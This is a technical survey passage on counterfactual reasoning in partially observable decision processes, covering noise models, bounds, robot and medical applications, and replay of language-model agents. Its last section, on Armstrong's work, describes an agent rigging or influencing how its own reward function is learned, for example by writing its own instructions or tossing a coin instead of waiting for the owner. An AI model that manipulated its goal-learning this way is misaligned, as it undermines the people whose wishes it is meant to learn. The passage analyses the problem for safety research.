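*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds Gumbel noise to POMDPs in which several agents share an environment, using it for both the hidden transitions and the observations. In the Tiger problem, Gumbel noise settles the earlier question about the agent that heard "right" when the tiger was on the left. Had the tiger been on the right, "right" would have been more likely and "left" less likely, so the agent would certainly have heard "right" again. This amounts to assuming that a clatter caused the error. Counterfactual stability rules out the explanation that the agent sometimes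 confuses its left and right, because in that case it would have heard "left".

### Objections and replies

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other model with the same probabilities. They left open whether other models satisfy their condition, counterfactual stability. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that others do by calculating the lowest and highest answers that stable models allow in a medical example and finding that the two differed. So even someone who accepts counterfactual stability needs a further reason to choose Gumbel noise.

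Counterfactual stability can also permit answers that an expert would reject. In an example from the same paper, the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient has the "better" outcome. Stability still allows that the patient would have had the bad outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but leaves that of "bad" unchanged. The Gumbel-max model gives this counterfactual outcome a probability of about 6%.

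The answer also depends on how the modeller names the outcomes, even when the environment stays the same. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that what happened has no immediate influence on the counterfactual if the two actions have no possible outcome in common. In Armstrong's example, each of two actions leads to one of two states that the other action cannot reach, so the Gumbel-max model treats the outcomes as independent. If the modeller instead describes the same states only as "win" and "lose", and each action wins half the time, the two actions share their outcomes. The model then makes it certain that a win under one action would have been a win under the other.

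*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the model anyway because it gives a definite answer and makes the noise easy to sample. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds that the model is simple, well understood and widely used. The 2024 paper also gives a more principled argument, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's theory of choice, in which a chooser gives each option a score with some random error and picks the highest. It argues that if the choice probabilities have the form that language models use, Gumbel noise is the only natural option, though it grants that other mechanisms are possible.

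The argument from choice theory is good when something actually scores options and picks the best, but it is weak for a slipping wheel or a spreading infection. For a language model, an engineer can often do better than either argument by looking up how the software turns random numbers into words.

Lorberbom and colleagues propose choosing the noise model by how well it serves a purpose. They treat an SCM as a *coupling*, a joint distribution over the outcomes of two actions that preserves each action's outcome probabilities. In the four-outcome example, the Gumbel-max coupling keeps the outcome the same 60% of the time, although 70% is possible. They prove that this coupling always reaches at least half the maximum, and that no single mechanism reaches the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes.

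Their alternative is to train a mechanism so that its estimates of the difference between two treatments vary as little as possible. This is sensible for estimating the average difference, because every mechanism with the right probabilities gives the same average, and one with less variable estimates needs fewer samples. But lower variance is no reason to believe what the mechanism implies about a particular patient.

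### Calculating the range

Instead of choosing one SCM, an agent can find the lowest and highest answers that any compatible SCM gives. This is called partial identification. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) formulates it as minimizing and maximizing the counterfactual probability over all SCMs that reproduce the known distribution and satisfy the modeller's other assumptions.

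The answer is simple when the two actions have no outcomes in common. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and q the probability of some outcome under the alternative. The probability that the alternative would have led to that outcome is

- at least max(0, (p + q − 1) ÷ p), and
- at most min(1, q ÷ p).

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, and imagine 100 occasions, each with its own noise. The action taken leads to the observed outcome on 90 of them, and the alternative leads to the outcome in question on 80. These two groups must share at least 70 occasions, because there are only 100, and they can share at most 80. The agent knows it is on one of the 90, so the counterfactual probability is between 70/90 (0.778) and 80/90 (0.889).

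If both probabilities are 0.5, each group has 50 occasions. The groups may be identical or share no occasions, so the range is 0 to 1 and the formula doesn't narrow the answer in Armstrong's example.

The same formula applies to actions that share outcomes, as long as the modeller makes no further assumptions. It covers several of the earlier examples:

| Counterfactual question | p | q | Range |
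|---|---|---|---|
| Two fairly reliable actions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.778–0.889 |
| Armstrong's two actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Would Bob have come to the party if Ann had? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.889–1 |
| Would the agent have heard "right" with the tiger on the right? | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0–1 |
| Would a safer action have prevented a rare accident? | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.8–1 |

Bob's range includes both of Balke and Pearl's answers, 90% and 100%. People are especially likely to ask about unlikely failures, and the last row shows why surprising events like these are hard to explain. The lower limit is above zero only if p and q add up to more than 1. After an accident that had a 5% chance of happening, the agent can be sure that the alternative had some chance of preventing it only if the alternative avoids accidents more than 95% of the time.

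In a larger environment, the calculation has to cover every state and action. Junzhe Zhang, Jin Tian and Elias Bareinboim showed in 2022 how to do this by giving a probability to every possible rule that maps each state and action to a next state. There are usually far too many rules to list, as with Armstrong's environment policies.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) proves that the list is unnecessary when the agent can see the state. The range for any transition depends only on the probabilities for two state-action pairs, the one that occurred and the one in question, so short formulas like the one above give the exact limits. In the paper's tests, computing the ranges was 4 to 251 times as fast as sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

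### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Wide ranges compound over several turns, until the agent can say almost nothing about where a different plan would have led. Lally and colleagues therefore add counterfactual stability and a second assumption, which they call *counterfactual monotonicity*. It has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it would ordinarily be.
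- An outcome that could have occurred but didn't cannot be more likely than it would ordinarily be.

Lally and colleagues motivate the second part with a three-state example. From state 0, the environment moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose it starts in state 0 and is observed moving to state 1. The Gumbel-max model then implies that, had it started in state 1, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.35 and to state 2 with probability 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this change unreasonable, because states 0 and 2 were equally likely from state 0 and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour either. Under their assumption, the probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

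Applying all these approaches to the four-outcome example gives:

| What the modeller assumes | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent outcomes for different actions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Nothing | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Stability | 0–1 | 0 | 0–1 |
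| Stability and monotonicity | 0.5–1 | 0 | 0–0.5 |

The third row is the rule Armstrong and Beckers use. It satisfies monotonicity but not stability, because it allows outcome 3. Monotonicity and stability can therefore contradict each other, even though each sounds natural.

Monotonicity can also exclude a coherent explanation. In the party example, it rules out the possibility that Bob, when angry with Ann, does the opposite of whatever she does, and this lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.9. In the three-state example, it replaces a range of 0 to 1 with a single number, although the agent has learned nothing new. Lally and colleagues reply that their assumptions reflect how observations should normally change beliefs, and that a user can drop them where an expert doubts them. They also provide formulas for assuming only stability and for assuming neither.

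On average the assumptions made little difference in the environments they tested. There were two versions of GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid with a dangerous square, one with fairly predictable moves (0.9) and one with much less predictable moves (0.4). The others were a navigation task called Frozen Lake, a simulation of sepsis treatment, and an aircraft-control task. For each recorded episode, Lally and colleagues calculated the range for every transition and then found the policy with the best guaranteed reward, meaning its expected reward under the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. They evaluated policies based on the Gumbel-max model in the same way:

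| Environment | Average width of the ranges, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, policy from ranges | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (0.9) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld (0.4) | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

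The policies based on ranges were designed for the worst case, so they were bound to do well on this test, and the size of the gap is more informative. In the sepsis task, the worst-case reward was comfortably positive for the policy based on ranges but slightly negative for the policy that relied on one noise model. The test is also somewhat unfair to the Gumbel-max policies, because the Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity and so may not be among the models used to judge them. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a higher average reward, for example after one sepsis episode that had ended badly.

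### Adding uncertainty about the probabilities

So far the agent has needed to know the transition probabilities exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, by the same three researchers, removes that requirement. The agent first calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability from its data. It then looks for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all noise models and all transition probabilities within those intervals.

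For actions with no outcomes in common, the new limits are

- max(0, (q_low + p_low − 1) ÷ p_low) and
- min(1, q_high ÷ p_low).

If the data show only that p is between 0.88 and 0.92 and q between 0.78 and 0.82, the range widens from 0.778–0.889 to 0.75–0.932. More data would narrow it, but never to less than its original width, which comes from the unknown noise.

The paper's GridWorld (0.9) test shows the same effect over whole episodes. The researchers took 100 episodes recorded under a poor policy and calculated how much reward a better policy would have earned in each. The better policy's true expected reward is 333, and the counterfactual rewards should average out to that figure. The average limits were:

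| Trajectories used to estimate the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

All the ranges contain 333. With 100,000 trajectories, the range is 164 points wide. Unknown noise accounts for 138 of those points, so collecting more data could remove only the other 26. An engineer who needed a narrower range would do better to find out how the environment's randomness works.

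Estimating the probabilities also had little effect on worst-case reward. With 100,000 trajectories, the policies based on ranges had an average worst-case reward of 283 in GridWorld (0.9), the same as with exact probabilities. Policies that used the Gumbel-max model with the same data averaged 227. In Frozen Lake, the policies based on ranges averaged 35 and the Gumbel-max policies averaged −5.

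The researchers also used the ranges to find the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have guaranteed a better result. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of the paths would have reached it, even under an unfavourable noise model. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a figure for the number of changes needed.

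Both studies assume that the agent can see the state, which rules out most POMDPs, and that it knows in advance which transitions are possible. The second study needs the latter assumption because a transition that never appears in the data might be impossible or merely rare, and the formulas differ for the two cases. It mentions that an agent could instead assume a minimum probability for every possible transition and infer from data which transitions are possible. Partial observability and hidden factors that influenced the recorded actions are left for future work.

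### Ranges when the state is hidden

Haugh and Singal had already calculated ranges for a model with hidden states, though they assume its probabilities are known. In their example, an insurer wrongly refused to pay for a woman's mammograms, and she later died of breast cancer. The legal question is how likely it is that she would have lived if the insurer had paid.

The model has seven hidden states, from healthy through undiagnosed and diagnosed cancer to recovery or death, and each turn lasts six months. The method first samples 100 possible histories of the disease that fit the patient's record. It then searches for the noise model that makes her survival most likely, averaged over those histories, and the one that makes it least likely. The same noise model must apply on every turn, so the search multiplies its unknown probabilities together, which makes it much harder than the linear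 problem for a single transition. The search would involve more than 10⁴¹ unknowns, but leaving out impossible transitions reduced this to 16,124. The longest cases took about two hours.

The results depend heavily on how the patient died. If nobody had diagnosed the cancer, she would have survived with a probability of at least 0.85. The range of possible values was about 10 percentage points wide, or 5 assuming counterfactual stability. It shrank to about 1 point when Haugh and Singal assumed that better care never makes a patient's condition worse. Doctors can judge that assumption more easily than an abstract rule about ratios.

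If doctors had found the cancer and started treatment shortly before she died, the lower limit was close to zero and the range was much wider. In the model, a patient with invasive cancer has a probability of dying of only about 0.01 per turn with treatment, compared with 0.15 without it. Her death was therefore surprising, and surprising events leave the noise most uncertain. Her cancer may have been unusually aggressive, in which case earlier screening might not have saved her. Simulating the better policy without using her record gave a survival probability near 1 in both cases.

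Haugh and Singal (2024), in *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino*, apply the idea to a textbook hidden Markov model. A casino secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one, and the question is how much of its winnings came from cheating. Suppose the loaded die shows a six half the time and has just rolled one. The formula for ranges gives a probability between 0 and 1/3 that the fair die would also have shown a six. If the two dice are independent, the probability is 1/6. If the other five faces of the loaded die are equally likely, the Gumbel-max model gives 1/3, the highest possible value and the most favourable to the casino. Haugh and Singal have since returned to insurance in *Bounding Counterfactual Outcomes of Health Insurance Delay-and-Deny Practices*.

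An agent that had learned its POMDP from observations would need to calculate a range for each model that fits its data and report the lowest and highest limits overall, which none of these studies does. A single model would not be enough, because models with different transitions can make identical predictions, as the two floating POMDPs do.

### Continuous outcomes

A modest assumption is sometimes enough to give a counterfactual question a single answer. An outcome that is a quantity, such as a distance, can reveal the noise exactly, whereas an outcome from a short list leaves many values of the noise possible.

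*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves one such result. If the outcome is a single number, and more noise always raises it whatever the agent does, then the outcome would have been at the same percentile under a different action. Suppose a boat's sideways drift follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 metres and a standard deviation of 10 on one heading, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on another. If the boat drifted 12.8 metres on the first heading, which is the 90th percentile, it would have drifted 75.6 metres on the second, which is the 90th percentile there. The agent needs only the two distributions, which it can learn from ordinary data.

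The assumption about direction is essential. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) gives an example in which a coin toss selects one of two settings and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. In the first setting, the outcome is U. In the second, it is U − 1 in one model and −U in another. Both models predict that outcomes in the second setting are spread evenly between −1 and 0. But if the outcome in the second setting was −0.3, the first model implies that it would have been 0.7 in the first setting, and the second model implies 0.3.

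Rank is also not enough when there are two disturbances. If both wind and current push the boat, the same drift can come from a strong wind or a strong current, but the boat would drift differently in the two cases on a heading that sheltered it from the wind.

In many physical systems, the same noise can have opposite effects in different situations. For example, the same small push can move an object left or right depending on where a robot is touching it. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) allows for this under two conditions. First, in any given situation, each value of the noise must lead to a different outcome. Second, if two models make the same predictions, the rule for converting one model's noise into the other's must be the same in every situation. Together, these conditions guarantee that the models agree on all counterfactuals.

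The second condition is hard to establish. For any one-dimensional mechanism that reverses direction, a rival that never reverses fits the data equally well, so observations cannot show that a mechanism reverses. Converting the noise of one mechanism into that of the other takes a different rule in different situations. Someone has to know from the physics that the mechanism reverses, or build a preference for reversing mechanisms into the learner.

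Tan and colleagues take the second approach, using a network that can switch the direction of each mechanism and a training penalty that discourages unstable conversions. On artificial data with sudden reversals, its mean squared error on counterfactuals was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a method that assumes a fixed direction. It also correctly predicted every counterfactual success or failure in one test of a simulated robot opening a door. In a pushing task where reversals were rarer, it predicted success or failure correctly only 56% of the time, while a simple linear model was correct 75% of the time.

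## Computing the counterfactual and checking it

An agent that has estimated a model can answer counterfactual questions by simulation. If the model has few enough states to list, the procedure is:

1. Smooth the history, which means working out the probability of each hidden state on each past turn, given what the agent observed both before and after it.
2. Sample a hidden state at the point where the alternative begins. If the question requires the same noise, sample the random draws too.
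3. Replace the agent's actions with the alternative ones, or with the choices of another policy.
4. Run the model forward and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then repeat everything with each other model that fits the data about equally well.

Smoothing takes two passes through the record. The forward pass is the ordinary belief update. The backward pass starts from the last turn and revises each earlier belief bₜ:

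P(sₜ = s | hₙ) = bₜ(s) × Σ T(s′ | s, aₜ₊₁) × P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | hₙ) ÷ P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | hₜ, aₜ₊₁)

The sum is over the next states s′. Its last two terms compare how probable s′ is in hindsight with how probable it was in advance, so a state becomes more probable if it often leads to states the agent probably reached. The formula works because, once we know the state on turn t + 1, later observations add no information about turn t. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) uses the same fact to infer the stage of a patient's disease at each point from the full history of tests, then calculates a counterfactual probability of diagnosis.

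A fresh-noise question needs only the state at the point of divergence. For a same-noise question, the program has to sample the whole sequence of hidden states, starting with the last and sampling each earlier state given the one after it. Sampling each turn separately can produce impossible sequences. If an agent in the Tiger problem has heard one "left" and one "right", the tiger is equally likely to be on either side on each turn, so separate samples would make it switch sides half the time, although listening never moves it. For each step, the program then samples a noise value that would have produced that step under the chosen noise model.

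The result has a sampling error. For the first floating POMDP, where the hindsight answer is 0.461, 1,000 simulations give a standard error of 0.016, about as large as the gap between the two POMDPs. Using 100,000 simulations reduces the error to 0.0016. More simulations don't reduce the disagreement between models, so the agent should report the range of their answers. When the agent can see the state, it can report a range with a known level of confidence. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* proves that if the intervals for the transition probabilities contain the true model with 90% probability, the resulting counterfactual intervals are right with at least 90% probability.

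### Particles and unlikely histories

When there are too many states to list, a program can use a particle filter, which replaces the table of probabilities with perhaps 1,000 guesses at the state, called particles. On each turn, the program moves every particle at random according to the transition model and weights it by the probability of the actual observation given that particle's state. It then draws a new set of 1,000, in which heavy particles tend to appear several times and light ones to disappear.

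An unlikely observation can leave nearly all the weight on a few particles. Suppose 10 particles are in a state that produces the observation with probability 0.9, and the other 990 are in a state that produces it with probability 0.001. The 10 then have 90% of the weight. The effective sample size, usually measured as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 12.

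After many turns of copying, all the particles may descend from one or two early ones, leaving almost no variety in the hindsight guesses about the early turns. The program can avoid this by storing every turn's particles and making a backward pass that chooses among all of them.

Using more particles helps if something rare happened. But a history can also look unlikely because the model is wrong, and if the model gives it a probability of zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer. Any particular long history is improbable, so a better test than the probability alone is to simulate many histories from the model under the same policy and compare their probabilities with that of the real one. If the real history is less probable than 999 out of 1,000 simulated ones, the model probably lacks something. A counterfactual computed from it would attribute the surprising events to whatever hidden state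 or noise the model allows.

### The Sokoban experiments

Buesing and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the procedure in a POMDP based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and earns 10 more for solving the puzzle within 50 turns.

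To hide the state, the experimenters made each square look empty with probability 0.9 on every turn, except near the agent. A distant square therefore has a 41% chance of showing its contents at least once in 5 turns, 88% in 20 turns and 99.5% in 50. The moves involve no chance once the starting layout is fixed, so the layout is the main thing to infer.

The first experiment used records of an agent that moved at random to estimate how well three policies, ranging from almost perfect to almost random, would do. Ordinary model-based evaluation runs each policy on newly generated layouts, while the counterfactual method runs it on layouts inferred from the recorded episodes. With a perfect model, both would give the same average. But the neural network often generated unsolvable layouts, which led to large errors. The errors shrank as the network received more of each recorded episode, and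 with all 50 turns the estimates were accurate. Reweighting the records without a model failed, with a relative error above 0.8 for every policy, because random play was too different from the policies being evaluated.

In the second experiment, the agent learned a policy from ten alternative versions of each recorded episode. It did better than an agent that learned from invented layouts and one that inferred the layout from the first observation alone. It also did better than a method that used no model, which Buesing and colleagues note is unsurprising because only their agent had access to the rules of the game.

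The main limitation is that the experimenters supplied the true transitions, observation probabilities and rewards, and gave the network the true layouts during training. The learning agent's simulated episodes also drew on an already expert policy. The experiments therefore show that hindsight helps when the rules are simple and the variety of situations is hard to model, but not that an agent could discover the hidden structure itself. Because the moves involve no chance, the experiments also avoid having to choose a noise model for them. Buesing and colleagues warn that if an agent infers the situation badly, it may blame its own actions for something the environment caused and become too optimistic about the alternatives.

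Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, computed counterfactuals without a supplied simulator in a game where a dinosaur has to avoid obstacles. They trained an image-generating model on ordinary recordings. To predict what would have happened after a different action, they found the noise that made the model reproduce the actual next image, then generated a new image from the same noise with the action changed. The obstacles mostly stayed in the same place. Agents trained with these images hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with ordinary imagined futures. The 7.9% figure varied greatly across the 15 training runs, so a few very bad runs may explain much of the gap. The method also treats each image as the full state, so it does not address hidden states.

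### Robots and patients

Ricardo Cannizzaro's Oxford thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025), applies counterfactuals to a robot that stacks blocks. The robot uses an SCM of the task to find which change or combination of changes would most probably have altered the outcome, and then explains its finding in words. Cannizzaro demonstrated the system on a real robot but did not test whether the explanations help people, leaving that to future work.

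*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system for robots that push and grasp objects. After a failed push, the system infers the objects' mass and friction along with the momentary disturbance. It uses all of these to explain the failure. When planning another attempt, it keeps the mass and friction but samples a new disturbance, because the original will not recur. The system also uses the actual outcome to correct its simulations. Suppose a block moved 30 cm, but the model predicts 27 cm for that push and 40 cm for a harder one. The system adds the 13 cm difference to the actual 30 cm, giving 43 cm for the harder push. Any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it but reports no results.

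In medicine, most of the evidence comes from old records or simulations, according to the review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026). The review warns that simulating a patient under several treatments is not the same as counterfactual inference. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) explains that counterfactual inference also has to use what actually happened to the patient. If an untreated patient leaves hospital healthy, that is evidence about how the same patient would have done with treatment. The strength of that evidence depends on how the patient's outcomes with and without treatment are linked, which has to be assumed.

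### Language-model agents

Researchers can often answer a counterfactual question about a language-model agent by rerunning its task from the middle. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. After an agent fails, another model reads the whole run and proposes a different action at one step. The program restores the office to its state just before that step and checks that every earlier observation matches the original run. It then substitutes the new action and has the original agent continue from there five separate times.

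The program also makes five reruns with the agent's original action, as a placebo. If the replacement succeeds in three of its five reruns and the original action in one, the score is 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. These are fresh-noise counterfactuals because each rerun samples the agent's later choices again. That alone can change the outcome, and subtracting the placebo's success rate accounts for this effect.

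Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. The highest scorer, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The test includes only failures that agents rarely recovered from when they tried again, so it provides little evidence about failures due to bad luck. A successful replacement may also come after the first mistake, since a later action can sometimes repair it.

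Fresh noise can also make a step seem to have caused a failure when it didn't. Suppose an agent makes a random choice at step 6 that ruins the task 20% of the time, and the task fails this way in one run. Rerunning from step 2 succeeds 80% of the time because the agent makes the choice at step 6 again, so step 2 seems to matter. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore attributes the failure to the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome, which here is step 6. This rule found the right step in an artificial example with a known cause.

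Keeping the noise the same across runs would separate the steps more cleanly, but Shah points out that this is hard once two runs have produced different text. Language models on a provider's servers can also give different answers to identical inputs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

Some tasks need no estimated model. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), when an agent's code or proof step fails, the system makes up to four small edits and runs each through the same tests or proof checker.

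### Held-out predictions and repeated fits

A basic check on an estimated model is whether it predicts runs that were not used to fit it. This can reveal wrong probabilities and missing states. A model of the Tiger problem with only one hidden state would predict that two successive reports agree half the time, but they agree 74.5% of the time. The check should cover predictions several turns ahead, because a model with too few states can still predict the next reading correctly.

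The new runs should also come from a different policy. In the clinic example, more records from the same doctors would agree with a model that ignores severity, but a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would expose the error. When a trial is impossible, it may help to measure the hidden factor for a while. Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, consider a robot near an electromagnet that affects both which action the robot chooses and where it ends up. They suggest that a survey team with extra sensors record the magnet's influence before the robot works alone.

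Refitting from different starting points can reveal aliased states even when the model predicts well, but it can also miss them, so it is better to look for disagreement directly. The program can search all the models whose likelihood is close to the best for the ones that give the highest and lowest counterfactual answers. For the floating POMDPs, a thorough search would find answers at least as far apart as 0.410 and 0.537. A narrow gap is reassuring only if the search was thorough and allowed enough hidden states.

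### Replaying with the same random numbers

In a simulator, the experimenter can check the procedure's answer by rerunning an episode with the same random numbers and a different action. Reusing the seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, is not enough. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that once one run uses a random number that the other doesn't, all the later numbers may serve different purposes in the two runs.

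Suppose the sequence of random numbers for a Tiger problem begins 0.10, 0.90, 0.40, and a report is wrong when its number is above 0.85. An agent that listens twice gets a correct report, then a wrong one. If it opens a door first instead, the program uses 0.10 to place the tiger and 0.90 for the meaningless sound that follows. The agent then listens, and the program uses 0.40, so the report is correct. The error disappears only because the program used 0.40 instead of 0.90 for the agent's second action, but the replay makes it look as if opening the door prevented the error.

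Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) solve this in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* by calculating each random number from a label for the event that uses it. The number for "report on turn 2" is then 0.90 whatever the agent did on turn 1.

The programmer still has to decide how the number produces the event, and this is a choice of noise model. Three programs could all make the reports 85% accurate:

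| How the program produces the report | With 0.90 and the tiger on the left | With the same draw and the tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The report is wrong if the number is above 0.85 | "right" | "left" |
| The report is "left" if the number is below the probability of hearing "left" | "right" | "right" |
| Each side has its own number | "right" | "right" with probability 0.85 |

The first program makes the agent confuse left and right, the second behaves like the clatter, and the third makes the outcomes independent. Replay tests whether the procedure recovers the right answer for a given program, so it is good for finding coding errors and poor inference, but it can't establish which program resembles the real environment.

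Some consistency checks don't need a simulator. Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning lists properties that hold in every SCM. One consequence is that setting an action to the value it already had changes nothing, so a procedure that reuses the same noise must reproduce the original record when given the original actions. The WhatIf design also predicts the outcome of another action, infers the noise back from that prediction, and checks that the original action then gives the original outcome.

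A wrong noise model can pass both checks. Suppose the outcome of one action equals the noise. In one model, the outcome of the other action also equals the noise, and in a rival model it equals the noise with the sign flipped. If the noise is symmetric around zero, both models fit the data equally well. After an actual outcome of 0.7, the first predicts 0.7 for the other action and the rival predicts −0.7. Each model still recovers its own noise value correctly and gives 0.7 again for the original action.

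### The averaging test

A correct model's counterfactual answers average to the interventional value, as the Tiger problem showed. An experimenter can therefore test a model by trying the alternative on new runs and comparing the average result with the average counterfactual answer. If the difference is too large to be chance, the model, the inference or the records contain an error.

But every noise model with the right probabilities passes. Suppose action a wins with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.5. Let r be the probability that both would win on the same occasion, which depends on the noise model and can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. After a win with a, the probability that b would have won is r ÷ 0.6. After a loss, it is (0.5 − r) ÷ 0.4. Averaged over runs in which the agent took a, this gives

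0.6 × (r ÷ 0.6) + 0.4 × ((0.5 − r) ÷ 0.4) = r + 0.5 − r = 0.5.

| Noise model | r | b would have won, given that a won | b would have won, given that a lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much conflict as possible | 0.1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent outcomes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As much agreement as possible | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.5 |

After a loss, the models disagree completely about whether b would have won, but their averages are identical. Kim and colleagues prove that any compatible noise model also gives an agent learning a policy the right direction of improvement on average. So the policy's success is not evidence that the explanations of particular failures are true.

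Models with the wrong hidden states can also pass the check. In the floating example, the first POMDP gives a hindsight answer of 0.461 after a reading of 1 and 0.375 after a reading of 0, while the second gives 0.446 and 0.385. Each model's answers average 0.41. Even a model of the Tiger problem that leaves out the tiger can pass if it assigns the left door a value of −83.5 regardless of what was found behind the right door.

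The average has to include every run or a random sample of runs. Engineers mostly ask about failures, but an average over failures alone need not match the interventional value. Passing the check is also weaker evidence when the procedure gives a range for each run, as in the GridWorld test described earlier, because a wide enough range will always contain the right value.

### Faults and their signs

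| Fault | Sign | Checks that can miss it | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few states | A larger model predicts new runs better, especially several turns ahead | Predicting only the next reading; the averaging test | Add states until predictions on new runs stop improving |
| Aliased states | Models that fit equally well give different fresh-noise answers | Prediction on new runs; the averaging test | Return to the same hidden state and try again, or report the range |
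| Confounded records | Predictions hold for new records from the same source but fail when a coin toss chooses the actions | Prediction on records from the same source; averaging, if the interventional value comes from the same model | Run a trial, record what the decision-maker knew, or use proxies |
| Wrong noise model | No sign in single runs, though other noise models with the same probabilities give different same-noise answers | All the checks above, unless the simulator is itself the environment | Find out how the mechanism works, or report the range |

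## When an agent learns its goal from counterfactuals

Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants it to tidy or to cook, so its designers program it to do whatever the owner says. If cooking is easier, the robot will get more reward when the owner says "cook", which gives it a reason to influence the answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described this conflict between learning new values and following current ones. Armstrong later tried to remove the motive by having the agent pursue what the person *would have said* had the agent behaved differently. The agent's goal then depends on the hidden structure its designers assume the environment has.

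### Rigging and influence

In this work, a learning process is any rule that turns an agent's history into probabilities for possible reward functions. The definition even covers a robot that writes "cook" on a note and then takes the note as its instructions. That process is *riggable*, because the robot can push it towards the goal it prefers. In an *unriggable* process, the robot's actions don't change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by probability.

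An agent can still interfere with an unriggable process. In the forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong imagines an agent that can either wait for a human to choose its reward function or choose one at random, say by tossing a coin. Each reward function comes up half the time either way, so the agent can't favour one, but it may prefer the coin because it is faster. Suppose each reward function gives 10 points for a different chore, and waiting loses 1 point. The agent then expects 9 points from waiting and 10 from tossing the coin. By the human's standard, tossing the coin is worth only 5 points, because the agent then does the wrong chore half the time.

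A process for learning a goal is *influenceable* if the agent can change facts that the goal depends on. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the goal depends only on facts that the agent cannot change, so the agent can only find out what they are.

### Three models of the same choice

Armstrong's remedy begins with a default policy, which here is to wait. The agent then asks which reward function it would have ended up with under that policy:

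P(R | hₜ) = Σ P(s₀ = s | hₜ) × P(R | s₀ = s, default policy)

The sum is over the possible starting states. The agent can learn about the starting state but can't change it, so the process is uninfluenceable. What the agent learns, however, depends on how its designers model the human's choice and the coin. The three example environments from earlier give three different results:

| What the POMDP assumes | Probability that the human wants tidying, after the human says "tidy" | The same, after the coin says "tidy" |
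|---|---|---|
| One starting state, with chance deciding either result after the agent acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The starting state settles the human's choice, and the coin is random | 1 | 0.5 |
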